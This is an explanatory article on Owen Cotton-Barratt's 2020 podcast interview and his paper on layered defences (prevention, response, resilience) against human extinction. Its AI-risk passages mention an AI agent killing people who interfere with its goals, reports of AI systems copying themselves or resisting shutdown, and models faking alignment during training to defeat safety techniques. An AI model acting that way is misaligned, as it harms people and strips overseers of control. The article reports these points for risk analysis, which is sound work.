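# Owen Cotton-Barratt's 80,000 Hours interview on epistemic systems and layers of defence against global catastrophe

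## The December 2020 interview and the idea of an epistemic system

Owen Cotton-Barratt is a mathematician who studies how people and institutions should make decisions when they know very little about what they face. On 17 December 2020, 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that advises people who want to work on large global problems, released an interview with him as episode 89 of its podcast. Arden Koehler conducted the interview, which runs for about two hours and 38 minutes, and Keiran Harris produced it. *Owen Cotton-Barratt on epistemic systems & layers of defence* (Koehler and Harris, 2020) discusses how a society finds out what is true and important, and the barriers (prevention, response and resilience) that stand between an ordinary disaster and human extinction.

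Cotton-Barratt had been a guest before, on episode 28 of 80,000 Hours, *Owen Cotton-Barratt on why daring scientists should have to get liability insurance*. By the second interview he worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford University that the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded in 2005, initially for three years. Bostrom brought together philosophers, computer scientists, mathematicians and economists to study big questions about the future of civilisation, and tried to shield them from the usual academic pressures. The institute closed on 16 April 2024, according to its farewell statement and the journalist Tom Ough (*Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*).

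Roughly 55 minutes of the conversation are about extinction: how to classify the ways it could happen, how to keep small disasters from becoming large ones, and how likely a collapsed civilisation would be to die out. About an hour is about how people should act for the long term, including what most people should do if it matters as much as some philosophers think (Cotton-Barratt calls his answer "everyday longtermism"). The remaining half hour or so covers research careers and mathematics.

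No chapter of the interview is named after epistemic systems. The first phrase of the title refers mainly to the episode's introduction, which uses the idea to explain why Cotton-Barratt had set up a training programme for researchers. The idea is still relevant to the rest of the interview, because people have to notice a danger before they can build a defence against it.

### Four terms

An extinction risk is a possible process that ends with no humans left. Everyone may die at once, or survivors may try to rebuild and fail. One example is an asteroid large enough to kill everyone within a few years.

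An existential risk is a risk of permanently destroying humanity's potential. Extinction would do that, but so would a worldwide dictatorship that no later generation could overthrow, even with billions of people alive under it. Sandberg (2024), a long-serving researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, writes in his history *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that existential risk was one of the institute's core topics throughout.

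A global catastrophe is a disaster severe enough to threaten the future of civilisation, though it may leave survivors. Suppose a nuclear war ruined harvests for years and half of humanity starved. That would be a global catastrophe even if the survivors recovered. If they instead died out over the following century, the war would also have caused human extinction. People who worry about the war may never have asked how likely extinction would be after such a catastrophe, which is a separate question from how likely the war is.

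Longtermism is the view that the effects of our actions on the long-term future matter most, or are among the things that matter most. A longtermist with a million pounds to give away might spend it on making an engineered plague less likely to wipe out humanity, even if the same sum would do more visible good this year in a hospital. People don't have to be longtermists to want to avoid extinction, since it would kill everyone alive today. Longtermists give extinction more weight because they also count the loss of everybody who might have lived afterwards.

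### What an epistemic system does

An epistemic system is a process that directs attention, generates ideas and assesses which ideas are good. The episode's introduction gives academia and the traditional print media as its two examples.

In academia, grant committees and hiring panels direct attention, because researchers mostly work on what somebody will pay them to work on. Researchers generate the ideas, and referees, editors and rivals judge them over months or years. At a newspaper, an editor decides which stories to cover, a reporter writes an account of what happened, and the editor, the lawyers and eventually the readers judge it. A newspaper can do all this in an afternoon, but the haste leads to mistakes. The two systems also affect each other, because journalists report academic findings and their coverage influences which subjects politicians will fund. A whole society can be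 seen as one large epistemic system with many smaller ones inside it.

Any of the three functions can fail while the other two work well, and each failure can hide a danger in its own way.

Dangers get overlooked when it is nobody's job to look for them. Sandberg writes that academic funders prefer research with high prestige, a known track record, a clear target and a clear home in one discipline. The study of human extinction had none of these when the institute opened. A physicist might have known about asteroids and a doctor about plagues without either being paid to ask what could kill everyone. In early 2020, by contrast, the institute's biosafety team noticed a new coronavirus and warned colleagues to prepare to work from home. This is a colleague's recollection, and many people elsewhere noticed too, but it is some evidence that it helps to have staff whose job is to look for dangers.

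Ideas can fail to appear even where people are looking for them. In *AMA*, a written "ask me anything" session held on an online forum between late August and early September, Cotton-Barratt (2020) described academia as largely a competition for credit. Researchers keep early ideas to themselves for fear that someone else will publish first. If one researcher has half of an explanation and a stranger in another department has the other half, no one may ever put the two together. He thought the competition also did some good, because it makes people work through the details of an idea and find the clearest way to put it, which saves later readers time. He wanted more of that benefit with less secrecy, but did not claim to know how to get it.

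Bad judgement is perhaps the most dangerous failure, since it looks like knowledge. Sandberg describes a collaboration between the institute and the reinsurance company Amlin. Insurers use complex models to estimate their losses from hurricanes and other catastrophes, and the leading models are shared across the industry. If one of those models is wrong, the companies that rely on it will err in the same direction at the same time. A company that checks its figures against those of a competitor using the same model will find that they agree, but this is almost no evidence that the figures are right.

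Another piece of the institute's work, by Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, concerned judgements about very unlikely disasters, such as the fear that a particle accelerator might destroy the planet. When experts calculate a tiny probability, the chance that they have made a mistake somewhere in the theory, the model or the arithmetic can be much larger than the probability they report. The total risk has two parts:

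P(disaster) = P(disaster | calculation sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | calculation flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the calculation puts the risk at one in a billion, that one in a thousand such calculations contains a serious flaw, and that the real risk is one in ten thousand if this one is flawed. The second part is then one in ten million, about a hundred times the published figure. Nearly all of the risk comes from the possibility of error, and a referee who checks only whether the conclusion follows from the model would miss that risk.

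The introduction to the episode makes a much bolder claim, that the way these systems absorb, combine and organise information more or less settles the direction of the future. As it stands, that is too strong. A government can understand a danger and still leave it alone because acting would burden today's voters and benefit later generations. Two rival states can each see that an arms race is bad for both and carry on racing. Stretching "epistemic system" to include elections, treaties and prices would make the claim nearly true by definition, but not very useful. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that a society usually has to recognise a danger before it can act on it deliberately, and that societies differ in how well they recognise dangers.

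### The Research Scholars Programme

Cotton-Barratt's practical contribution was to run a small epistemic system, the Research Scholars Programme, which the institute launched in 2018. Sandberg writes that the institute attracted many applicants whenever it advertised a job, but staff often found them too focused on narrow topics and too little interested in connecting their research to other people's. The programme was meant to remedy this.

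The Future of Humanity Institute's *Research Scholars Programme* page describes the programme as somewhere between a research degree, a residency and a research fellowship. Scholars drew a salary for two years and largely set their own priorities. Applicants had to list concrete questions they were curious about and projects that might be valuable for the world, then describe two projects in more detail and state their biggest concerns about each. Nobody held them to these proposals afterwards. Unlike doctoral students, who usually have to narrow down early, scholars could spend months working out which question was worth pursuing for the next several years.

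The organisers provided some structure, much of it optional. Scholars could take on up to four six-week projects a year, each with a supervisor, and a larger project of three to six months in the second year. They received criticism from a personal adviser every two weeks, in seminars on unfinished work, and in quarterly reviews with an advisory board they chose themselves. This arrangement is friendlier than anonymous peer review, and probably less critical of weak ideas.

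In the forum session, Cotton-Barratt said he had begun with an implicit theory of what he was doing, which included confidence that there was something valuable in this area and that trying would show where. He was wary of writing such a theory down too early, because the best available wording can be dumber than the intuition behind it, and people then follow the wording. He also admitted that this probably made him less explicit than he should be.

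Cotton-Barratt was definite that the shortage was of people who are decent at working out what to do among innumerable possibilities, and he said research was only one use for them. He had seen good results from mentoring junior researchers and thought the research community lacked mentors. He expected most of the value to come through the scholars' influence on other people, over roughly 40 years.

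He also described what failure would look like. The scholars would seem to be doing fairly good things but might have done more without the programme, perhaps because ordinary academic pressure is surprisingly motivating or because the community had become too inward-looking. To check for this, he and his colleagues asked scholars what they would otherwise have done, tracked where they went next, and compared them with people who had narrowly missed joining. Privacy was a concern because there were so few scholars, and in 2020 he had no plans to publish the results.

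The public record is therefore mostly the institute's own list of highlights, which its compilers call deliberately incomplete. Scholars co-wrote a study in *Science* of how well measures against COVID-19 worked in 41 countries, and advised the Czech and British governments during the pandemic. They also contributed to the January 2020 paper on defences against extinction that Cotton-Barratt discussed with Koehler. These achievements are impressive, but the list doesn't show what the same people would have done elsewhere, which is the comparison that matters by Cotton-Barratt's standard.

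The Future of Humanity Institute's *Next steps for departing research scholars* offers a hint about the inward turn. Of the first ten people to leave, eight made their plans public, and three of those took or kept posts at the institute itself. One of the three was Cotton-Barratt's co-author Max Daniel, who became a manager of the programme. Others went to a Washington research centre, Oxford's new Institute for Ethics in AI and the London School of Economics, and Ozzie Gooen received $200,000 to run his own research organisation. Eight people are too few to support a conclusion, and a new institute naturally hires people it has trained.

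The programme would not last much longer. In its May 2020 grant notice, *Future of Humanity Institute*, Open Philanthropy recommended £1,298,023 for hiring future scholars. But according to Sandberg, the Faculty of Philosophy froze the Future of Humanity Institute's fundraising and hiring that same year. Listeners in December 2020 heard that applications would open the following spring, though the organisers warned on their page that the timing was less certain than usual, partly because of the pandemic. The institute's *Summer Research Fellowship*, in which research scholars mentored the fellows, took no applications in 2021.

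The institute eventually lost its junior researchers because of the freeze. Late in 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, so the programme was over by April 2024 at the latest. A university spokesperson told Cherwell, Oxford's student newspaper, that closing the institute had been a "difficult decision". Sandberg blames bureaucracy for slowly suffocating the institute. One administrator invented a joke unit, the "Oxford", equal to the work of reading and writing 308 emails, the number needed to get one small, already approved grant into the institute's account. But Sandberg concedes that he and his colleagues put too little effort into university politics and several times misjudged how the rest of the university would take what they said.

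### Advice on research careers

The programme gave time to explore to people who had many ideas but no good way to choose between them, and who could otherwise spend years on the wrong question. It was never meant to replace the doctorate. The organisers told people who already knew what they wanted to work on that they might do better to start at once, among experts in the subject. When a forum user worried that life scientists would be disadvantaged by not having a traditional degree, Cotton-Barratt agreed that this counted against the programme in biosecurity, though not decisively, since a scholar could take a doctorate afterwards.

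Cotton-Barratt advised people to learn from several mentors, because good mentoring takes many small skills and nobody has them all. He also wanted a solid fraction of people in effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good, to spend part of their careers outside its organisations. They would learn from the best specialists, and the movement would be less cut off from the rest of intellectual life. He said that people who hoped to mentor others should read a lot of research, looking for flaws in the good pieces and strengths in the bad ones.

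Cotton-Barratt's advice for mathematicians was modest. The habits he found most useful were looking for the simplest way to frame a problem, being willing to make up a theory if it explains the thing in question, and tracking how certain each claim is. He could not tell whether mathematics had taught him these habits or he had been good at mathematics because he already had them.

Cotton-Barratt's clearest example of applied mathematics is a rule for research problems of unknown difficulty, which assumes that the benefit grows with the logarithm of the resources spent. Each doubling of resources therefore brings the same gain. Because the slope of log *x* is 1/*x*, an extra pound does ten times as much for a problem that has received £1 million as for an equally important one that has received £10 million. Cotton-Barratt listed this among his most valuable pieces of research, but wondered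 whether the logarithm was such an obvious choice that he had added little.

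## The January 2020 paper: how a disaster gets past prevention, response and resilience

Any event that wiped out humanity would have to differ in some way from everything in human history. But unprecedented things happen all the time, and although many are harmful, almost none could kill everyone. In their January 2020 paper *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg argued that this is because three layers of defence stop most disasters, and a disaster has to get past all three to cause extinction.

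### What each layer stops

Prevention lowers the chance that a catastrophe starts. People tend to expand activities that help them and avoid those that hurt them, so when a very harmful process starts, there must be a reason they didn't avoid it. People may not have caused it, as with an asteroid. They may have caused it without knowing, or known about it and failed to agree to stop.

Response lowers the chance that a catastrophe becomes global. Once people notice great harm, they can cooperate to contain it, unless the disaster disrupts their cooperation or already has too much momentum. The United Nations uses "response" to mean emergency help during and just after a disaster, but Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also include mitigation prepared in advance. A health ministry that stockpiles masks years before an epidemic is working on response, because the masks won't stop the epidemic from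 starting but may keep it small.

Resilience lowers the chance that a global catastrophe ends in extinction. People live all over the planet, and some go months without outside contact or have several years of food stored. To cause extinction, a disaster has to kill all of them too, or leave the survivors unable to recover. The chance of extinction is therefore the product of three probabilities, one for each layer.

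The paper classifies each risk by its origin, by how it scales up, and by its "endgame", meaning how it finally reaches everyone. Each label describes how the risk gets past one layer of defence, and so where people might stop it.

### Seven origins

A natural risk, such as a large asteroid heading for Earth, begins without human involvement. People may still be able to prevent the impact if astronomers find the asteroid early enough for engineers to deflect it.

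The other six classes depend on how many people it takes to cause the harm, and on whether those people foresee or intend it. The authors put the line between "few" and "many" at roughly 100,000 to a million people. Its exact position rarely matters, because most plausible cases are far from it. A company or a military unit is much smaller, and the population of a major power is much larger.

When a few people cause a disaster they did not know was possible, the risk is unseen. An example would be a new kind of high-energy physics experiment with a destructive effect the physicists had not imagined. If they knew of the danger and did not want it to happen, the risk is an accident, as when an engineered virus escapes from a laboratory despite safety precautions. If they wanted to do harm, as terrorists releasing the same virus would, the risk is malicious, even if they did not want to cause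 extinction.

A risk is latent when many people cause damage without knowing it, which usually requires the damage to be slow or indirect. Asbestos is a smaller-scale example, since builders used it widely before anyone realised it harmed people's health. If people know about the damage but carry on because they cannot coordinate, it is a commons risk. Global warming was a latent risk for decades and has become more of a commons risk as scientists have come to understand it. In a conflict risk, such as a world war, many people harm each other deliberately, though usually as a means to something else.

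These distinctions affect what is worth doing. A systematic search for new dangers might uncover an unseen or latent risk, but it would do little about a commons risk, where everyone already knows about the problem and the difficulty is getting them to agree.

### Three ways to scale and five ways to finish

The paper classifies scaling by what is happening at the moment when people could first react. A large risk, such as an asteroid strike, is already doing global damage by then, so any mitigation has to be in place beforehand. A leverage risk grows in a few big steps. In a nuclear war, for example, a handful of people can set off a chain of command that controls thousands of weapons. There is little time to intervene, but blocking a single step could stop the whole process.

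A cascading risk, such as an epidemic, grows through many moderate steps. This gives people more chances to respond, and early action helps much more than late action. If cases double every three days, a response that starts nine days sooner begins when there are an eighth as many cases. A long incubation period reduces this advantage because the disease spreads before anyone notices. The disaster may also disable the response, so the authors advise against using a computer to store the plan for a power cut.

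Three of the five endgame classes are direct, meaning the disaster itself kills everyone. A ubiquity risk is present everywhere people could live, like a deadly gamma-ray burst striking the whole planet. A vector risk, such as a pandemic, travels with people and would have to reach even submarine crews and isolated peoples to kill everyone. In an agency risk, a human group or a machine hunts down the survivors. This is especially hard to survive because the hunter can anticipate where people will hide, including remote shelters that might protect them from a virus.

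The other two classes are indirect. A habitat risk ruins the environment, for example when dust from an asteroid impact prevents farming for years. A capability risk destroys something that society needs for its long-term survival. For example, civilisation might collapse and never recover, and humanity might then die out from a danger that an advanced society could easily have avoided.

Direct and indirect risks can be hard to separate. A disaster that killed 99.9999% of eight billion people would leave 8,000 alive, so it would technically be indirect. But it would have to reach almost everyone, and the defences against direct risks would matter too.

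Cotton-Barratt and colleagues apply all three labels to five scenarios:

| Scenario | Origin | Scaling | Endgame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorists release an engineered pandemic | Malicious | Cascading | Vector |
| An asteroid strike causes an impact winter | Natural | Large | Habitat |
| A false alarm starts a nuclear war, and a nuclear winter follows | Accident | Leverage | Habitat |
| A conventional proxy war becomes nuclear, and civilisation never recovers | Conflict | Leverage | Capability |
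| Unforeseen rapid learning produces an AI agent that kills people to stop them interfering with its goals | Unseen | Leverage | Agency |

The table doesn't show which classes the world neglects most. A reader asked about this on an online forum, and one of the three authors replied that he had not thought it through, though his co-authors might have.

### The same weapon, two different wars

The two nuclear scenarios show why classifying disasters by weapon isn't enough. In one, a government launches the first strike because a faulty warning system has convinced it that it is under attack. Smoke from the burning cities then blocks the sunlight, and the survivors cannot grow enough food. In the other, one side in a conventional war chooses to use nuclear weapons. Some people survive the war and any nuclear winter that follows, but their descendants never rebuild an advanced society, and a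 later disaster kills them.

More reliable sensors and a slower launch procedure could prevent a nuclear war that begins with a false alarm. They would do much less to prevent one that begins through escalation, because the leaders intend to fire, so preventing that war is a job for diplomacy. The help survivors need also varies, from food that does not depend on sunlight in a nuclear winter to the knowledge and tools to rebuild after civilisation collapses.

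Both wars scale by leverage, so safeguards on the few people who can order a launch might help in either case. The endings are less fixed than they appear in the table, since a war that began by mistake could also lead to permanent collapse. A government preparing for nuclear war would have to plan for both.

### Making laboratories pay for the risk

The authors suggest compulsory insurance as one measure against accidents. A note in the paper credits the idea to an anonymous reviewer, which is slightly odd, because Cotton-Barratt had been arguing for it for years, beginning with *Beyond risk-benefit analysis*, a 2016 working paper he wrote with Farquhar and Snyder-Beattie.

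They were concerned about "gain-of-function" research, in which biologists give a virus new abilities. In 2012 several research groups made strains of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between mammals. Supporters said the work would improve vaccines and disease surveillance. Opponents feared that an accident could start a pandemic.

In his 2018 interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotton-Barratt said that even conscientious researchers could not give this danger its proper weight. Someone whose mistake killed five people would feel dreadful, but nobody could feel 100 million times worse about killing 500 million. Financial penalties are limited too, because a university with £1 billion in assets can lose only £1 billion, whether it causes £2 billion or £2 trillion of damage. Economists call such an institution "judgment-proof".

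Victims may also have nobody to sue. In 2007 foot-and-mouth disease escaped through badly maintained drains at Pirbright in England. Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie (2017) recount in *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* that prosecutors could not recover damages because they could not show that any particular party had been negligent. Taxpayers, farmers and shoppers bore the cost.

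They proposed making laboratories legally liable for such accidents even without negligence, and requiring them to buy insurance before starting risky work. The premium would be a project cost, like salaries and equipment.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a laboratory can answer a question with either of two experiments. One uses a dangerous live virus, costs £1 million and has a one in 100,000 chance of starting a pandemic. The other uses a weakened virus, costs £1.2 million and has a one in 10 million chance of starting one. Without insurance, the laboratory saves £200,000 by choosing the dangerous experiment.

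If an insurer had to pay £50 billion after a pandemic, the premium would be the chance of a pandemic multiplied by that payout, ignoring the insurer's expenses and profit. That comes to £500,000 for the live virus and £5,000 for the weakened one. The total costs would then be £1.5 million and £1.205 million, so the safer experiment would be cheaper. The laboratory would take the harm to strangers into account just by comparing the two budgets. It would also have a reason to buy better equipment, because a £100,000 filter that halved the risk from the live virus would cut the premium by £250,000.

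Funders would still judge whether the science was worth the full price. Farquhar and colleagues thought this was a major advantage, because the benefits of research are hard to measure. When the US government hired Gryphon Scientific to study gain-of-function work, the firm estimated the risk of accidents in numbers but could describe the benefits only in words.

In 2018, the interviewer objected that the scheme would charge researchers for the harm they might do without paying them for the good. Cotton-Barratt replied that governments and philanthropists already subsidise research because of its wider benefits, and that a valuable project could still win funding at the higher price.

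The scheme has two more serious weaknesses. The first is that no insurer could cover the worst case. Cotton-Barratt thought insurers might cover tens or perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars, while a very bad pandemic could cost trillions. If the pandemic in the example would really cost £5 trillion, the expected harm from the live-virus experiment is £50 million, and the premium covers only one per cent of it. The US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 is a precedent for this compromise. It made private nuclear operators strictly liable and required them to buy as much insurance as the market would sell.

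The other weakness is that nobody knows the right premium. Selgelid (2016), in *Gain-of-Function Research*, describes a dispute in which Lipsitch and Inglesby put the chance of causing a pandemic at 0.01% to 0.1% a year for each high-security laboratory. Fouchier, who had done some of the H5N1 experiments, argued that his precautions reduced the chance to once in 33 billion years. With a £50 billion payout, Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate implies an annual premium of £5 million to £50 million, while Fouchier's implies about £1.50.

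Gryphon Scientific's analysis was far more detailed, but its estimates still spanned a fifty-fold range. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) reports that the firm put the chance of an accidental pandemic from all such research in the United States at 0.002% to 0.1% a year.

Farquhar and colleagues hoped the profit motive would lead insurers to price the risk accurately. This works for car insurance, where a company that charges too little soon loses money. But an insurer covering laboratory pandemics could charge far too little for centuries before finding out. A government agency could instead assess the risk and collect a charge, which would avoid the cap and could also cover deliberate misuse of published results. But the agency would be more exposed to political pressure, and its estimates would be no more certain.

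The United States has since chosen prohibition and review. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), released in July, bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. Borderline projects need a full risk-benefit assessment and approval from an independent review body, according to CITI Program, which trains researchers in ethics and safety rules. Farquhar and colleagues hoped to avoid having to weigh risks against benefits in this way. A ban does remove the need to calculate an insurance premium. But the policy covers only federally funded work, as Infection Control Today (2026) reported, whereas a law requiring insurance could also cover private laboratories.

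### Is the AI danger still unseen?

The last scenario in the table came from a concern that an AI system might improve itself very quickly and decide to remove the humans who could interfere with its goals. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues classed this as unseen "to the extent that" nobody knew of a machine-learning algorithm that could behave this way. They classed its scaling as leverage, assuming that one sudden improvement would set it off, but said a rapid cascade was also possible.

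Many people now foresee the danger. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* described scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. According to the report, the systems of the time lacked the necessary capabilities but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. By August, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* could cite experiments on possible precursors to such a loss of control, including AI systems that copy themselves or resist being shut down.

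By the paper's definitions, the general danger now looks more like an accident risk. An accident is a harm that people did not intend but understood to some degree and foresaw as possible, even if they thought it unlikely. Experts still disagree widely about the odds, and some call loss of control implausible, as the security professionals' association ASIS noted in its summary of the February report.

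However, the classification depends mainly on what the people running the system know. According to a note in the paper, a risk can still be largely unseen if those people are substantially unaware of it, even if they have suspicions or others have warned about it. For example, if a developer understood loss of control in general but had no idea that a particular training run would produce a dangerous new ability, the resulting disaster would still be largely unseen.

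The change matters in practice because developers can do more about an accident. They can design failsafes for failures they have studied, or decide not to build a system that is too prone to them. For failures they haven't imagined, they have to rely on general caution and looking for warning signs. The other two labels stay the same, since foreseeing a hostile AI agent does not make it slower or easier to hide from.

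### Two rival classifications

Beard and Hobson (2024) reprinted two other classifications, both from 2018, in *An Anthology of Global Risk*. Shahar Avin and colleagues ask which vital system a disaster would break, how the damage would spread around the world, and why people would fail to prevent or limit it. They found that asteroid impacts, volcanic super-eruptions and nuclear wars could all block sunlight and cause mass starvation. Producing food without sunlight would help in all three cases, so it may be a better investment than someone studying only asteroids would think. The "habitat" label in the 2020 paper also links these disasters, but it is too broad to single out food.

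Avin and colleagues also pay more attention to failing institutions. Before the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, the authorities that supervised Japan's nuclear industry were also responsible for promoting it. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors treat bad governance separately, as a risk factor that weakens the defence layers, and they admit that their classes do not explain why governments fail to adopt good policies. But Avin and colleagues study disasters that kill a large share of humanity, and they say much less about whether the survivors would recover.

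Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Lauta and Matthijs Maas treat risk as hazard × vulnerability × exposure. The hazard is the outside threat, vulnerability is a weakness in society, and exposure is how the two come into contact. They worry about "boring apocalypses", in which a modest shock brings down a society that was already fragile. For example, if most of the world depended on a few staple crops, a single crop disease could do enormous damage. Somebody who starts with a list of deadly hazards could easily miss this danger. But their formula doesn't divide a disaster into stages, so it is less useful for deciding whether to prevent the disaster, contain it or help the survivors.

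Liu, Lauta and Maas also point out that people create some vulnerabilities on purpose. A government that keeps its missiles ready to launch on warning accepts some risk of accidental war because it believes this readiness deters its enemies. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors would classify such a war as an accident, and engineers might try to prevent it with better sensors. Liu, Lauta and Maas would also question the government's decision to keep the missiles on alert.

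## How to divide effort between the three layers, and the objections since 2020

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use a short calculation to help decide how to divide effort among the points where people could stop a disaster. It gives clear advice about a single risk, and most of the objections concern what it leaves out.

### The halving rule

For one risk (such as an engineered pandemic) and one period (such as the years until 2100), let *c* be the probability that the risk gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe. Let *g* be the probability that such a catastrophe becomes global, and *e* the probability that a global catastrophe ends in extinction.

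Extinction by this route requires all three steps, so its probability, *p*, is the three multiplied together:

*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *c* is 0.2, *g* is 0.1 and *e* is 0.05. Then *p* is 0.001, or one in a thousand. Halving any of the three halves *p* to 0.0005. But subtracting 0.04 lowers *p* more when the factor is smaller, because 0.04 is a fifth of *c* but four fifths of *e*. It leaves *p* at 0.0008 if subtracted from *c*, 0.0006 if subtracted from *g* and 0.0002 if subtracted from *e*.

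Planners should therefore ask how many times they can halve each probability for their money, rather than how many percentage points they can remove. They don't need to know *p* to do this, because a programme that halves *g* halves the risk of extinction whether that risk was one in a thousand or one in a million.

That helps because estimates of *p* are so poor. In *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the evidence, ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk from engineered pandemics as high as 1 in 30 over the coming century, while Millett and Snyder-Beattie thought extinction from an engineered pathogen extremely unlikely but didn't rule it out.

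The advantage disappears when a funder has to choose between risks, because the disputed probabilities matter again. Halving a risk of 1 in 30 lowers the probability of catastrophe by over 30,000 times as much as halving a risk of one in a million. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues left the choice between risks to later research.

### When to spread a budget

Suppose that in every layer the first halving costs 1 unit of money and the second costs 2. A planner who spends 3 units on prevention alone gets two halvings, which cut *p* to a quarter. A planner who spends 1 unit on each layer gets three halvings, which cut *p* to an eighth. Spreading the money works better because each layer's cheap, effective measures soon run out.

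If successive halvings never became more expensive, the planner should put everything into the cheapest layer. Even if costs do rise, a small budget may be best spent on one layer. Suppose successive halvings in prevention cost 1, 2 and 4 units, while the first halving costs 4 in response and even more in resilience. Someone with three units should spend them all on prevention. Response becomes an equally good option only for the next four units. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend defence in depth only where the total budget is fairly large. This advice suits governments better than a single donor, who can look at what others have already paid for and fund the cheapest remaining halving.

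Sometimes one layer is a poor use of money at any budget. A large asteroid impact would almost certainly do global damage, so *g* is close to 1. Halving *g* would mean keeping half of all such impacts from doing global damage, and nobody has an obvious way to do that. A smaller reduction would achieve little. If *g* is 0.98 and *e* is 0.1, cutting 0.05 from *g* lowers *p* by about 5%, while cutting 0.05 from *e* halves it. The money should go to finding and deflecting asteroids, and to securing food for the survivors.

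According to ÓhÉigeartaigh, astronomers have already traced the paths of 95% of asteroids more than a kilometre across, and the estimated chance of one that size hitting Earth in the coming century is 1 in 120,000. Tracking asteroids shows whether any need to be deflected.

### When the layers fail together

A government too disorganised to inspect its laboratories may also be too disorganised to run a quarantine. If the layers share weaknesses like this, the three together may protect people much less than they seem to.

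The formula allows for this because *g* and *e* are conditional. *g* is the chance that response fails in the cases where prevention has already failed, and those may well be the cases with a bad government. The mistake is to multiply the layers' average failure rates.

Suppose the world will face one of two equally likely threats. One has a 0.9 probability of getting past each layer, and the other has a 0.1 probability. On average each layer fails half the time, and multiplying the averages gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. But the first threat causes extinction with probability 0.729 and the second with probability 0.001, so the true probability of extinction is 0.365, nearly three times as high. Multiplying the conditional probabilities gives the right answer. Although *c* is 0.5, *g* is 0.82 and *e* is about 0.89, because a threat that has got past one layer is probably the more dangerous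 one.

Averages can also mislead people about what to fix. Suppose two improvements to the resilience layer would each reduce its average failure rate by 0.05. One stops the milder threat completely at that layer, and the other lowers the dangerous threat's chance of getting through from 0.9 to 0.8. The first lowers the risk of extinction by 0.0005 and the second by 0.0405, which is 81 times as much.

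Developers of AI systems face the same problem when they combine several safety techniques in the hope that one will work where another fails. Dung and Mai (2025) point out in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that for ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time, the chance that all fail together is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but 10% if they always coincide.

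Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for giving AI systems safe goals against seven conditions that might defeat them. Three techniques that are easy to add to current training methods shared five of the seven weaknesses. All three might fail, for example, if a system learned early in its training to pretend to have the goals its developers wanted. Dung and Mai worked from theory and published research rather than new experiments, and call their analysis exploratory.

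They advise favouring techniques that fail in different circumstances, even over somewhat more reliable ones, and this advice applies to other dangers too. If an existing safeguard fails 10% of the time, adding a second that fails in exactly the same cases leaves the joint failure rate at 10%. Adding a less reliable one that fails 30% of the time, independently of the first, cuts it to 3%.

Work on one layer can also change another. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of travel restrictions during a pandemic, which might slow the spread but also delay research on a treatment that would stop the disease from killing people. A measure that halves *g* but doubles *e* does not reduce the risk of extinction. They acknowledge that they did not model such interactions, so the halving rule is reliable only for measures that have little effect on the other two probabilities.

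### Risk factors

Two planes collided on a runway in Tenerife in 1977, in the deadliest accident in aviation history. Controllers had diverted traffic there after terrorists attacked another airport, and the Tenerife airport became so congested that planes could no longer use separate routes for taxiing and taking off. The attack had indirectly removed the precaution that would have kept the two planes apart.

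Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use the accident to explain risk factors, which are events or conditions that weaken the defence layers without themselves threatening extinction. A regional war, for example, can make governments less willing to cooperate against other dangers, even if it never spreads. Some risk factors develop slowly, such as countries specialising and depending more on each other, which may make it harder for survivors of a disaster to manage alone. Another risk factor, poor decision-making, can weaken all three layers at once.

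Modest changes to all three layers multiply into a large change in *p*. If a risk factor raises *c*, *g* and *e* by half each, *p* becomes about 3.4 times as large (1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5). A reform that lowers each of them by a fifth cuts *p* almost in half. Better international cooperation might therefore be worth as much as a major success against one hazard, and it would help against many. Whether cooperation would also be cheaper is unknown. The 2020 paper leaves open whether the next pound should go to single risks, classes of risk or risk factors.

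A global catastrophe makes the world more vulnerable to the next one. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that a world recovering from a nuclear war might not have the resources to deflect an asteroid. He still regards total extinction as "a very high bar", even for several threats combined.

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, doubt that anyone can neatly separate risks from risk factors. Ord makes a similar distinction, and they object that it rewards whoever can tell the most complete story about how a hazard would kill everyone. People who ask whether climate change could do that alone may dismiss it, when they should ask how much it raises the overall chance of extinction. This is a fair complaint about lists of deadly hazards, but it applies less to Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, who concede that the line is blurred and want researchers to study how smaller disasters damage the three layers.

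### Would a collapsed civilisation die out?

In 2020 Cotton-Barratt and colleagues wrote that how likely a collapsed civilisation is to never recover was an important open question. Luisa Rodriguez, who had researched it at the Future of Humanity Institute and elsewhere, gave an optimistic answer in another 80,000 Hours interview, *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021).

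Survivors could die out within a few decades, or they could get stuck at a low level of technology until something else killed them. Rodriguez thinks dying out within decades is unlikely because a disaster would not affect everywhere equally. A nuclear winter might end farming across much of the Northern Hemisphere while people in New Zealand went on fishing and growing potatoes. A smaller population could also live longer on what was left behind. Grain stocks would last only a week or two if half of humanity survived, but they could last for years if 99% of people had died. About 300 survivors might be enough to rebuild the species.

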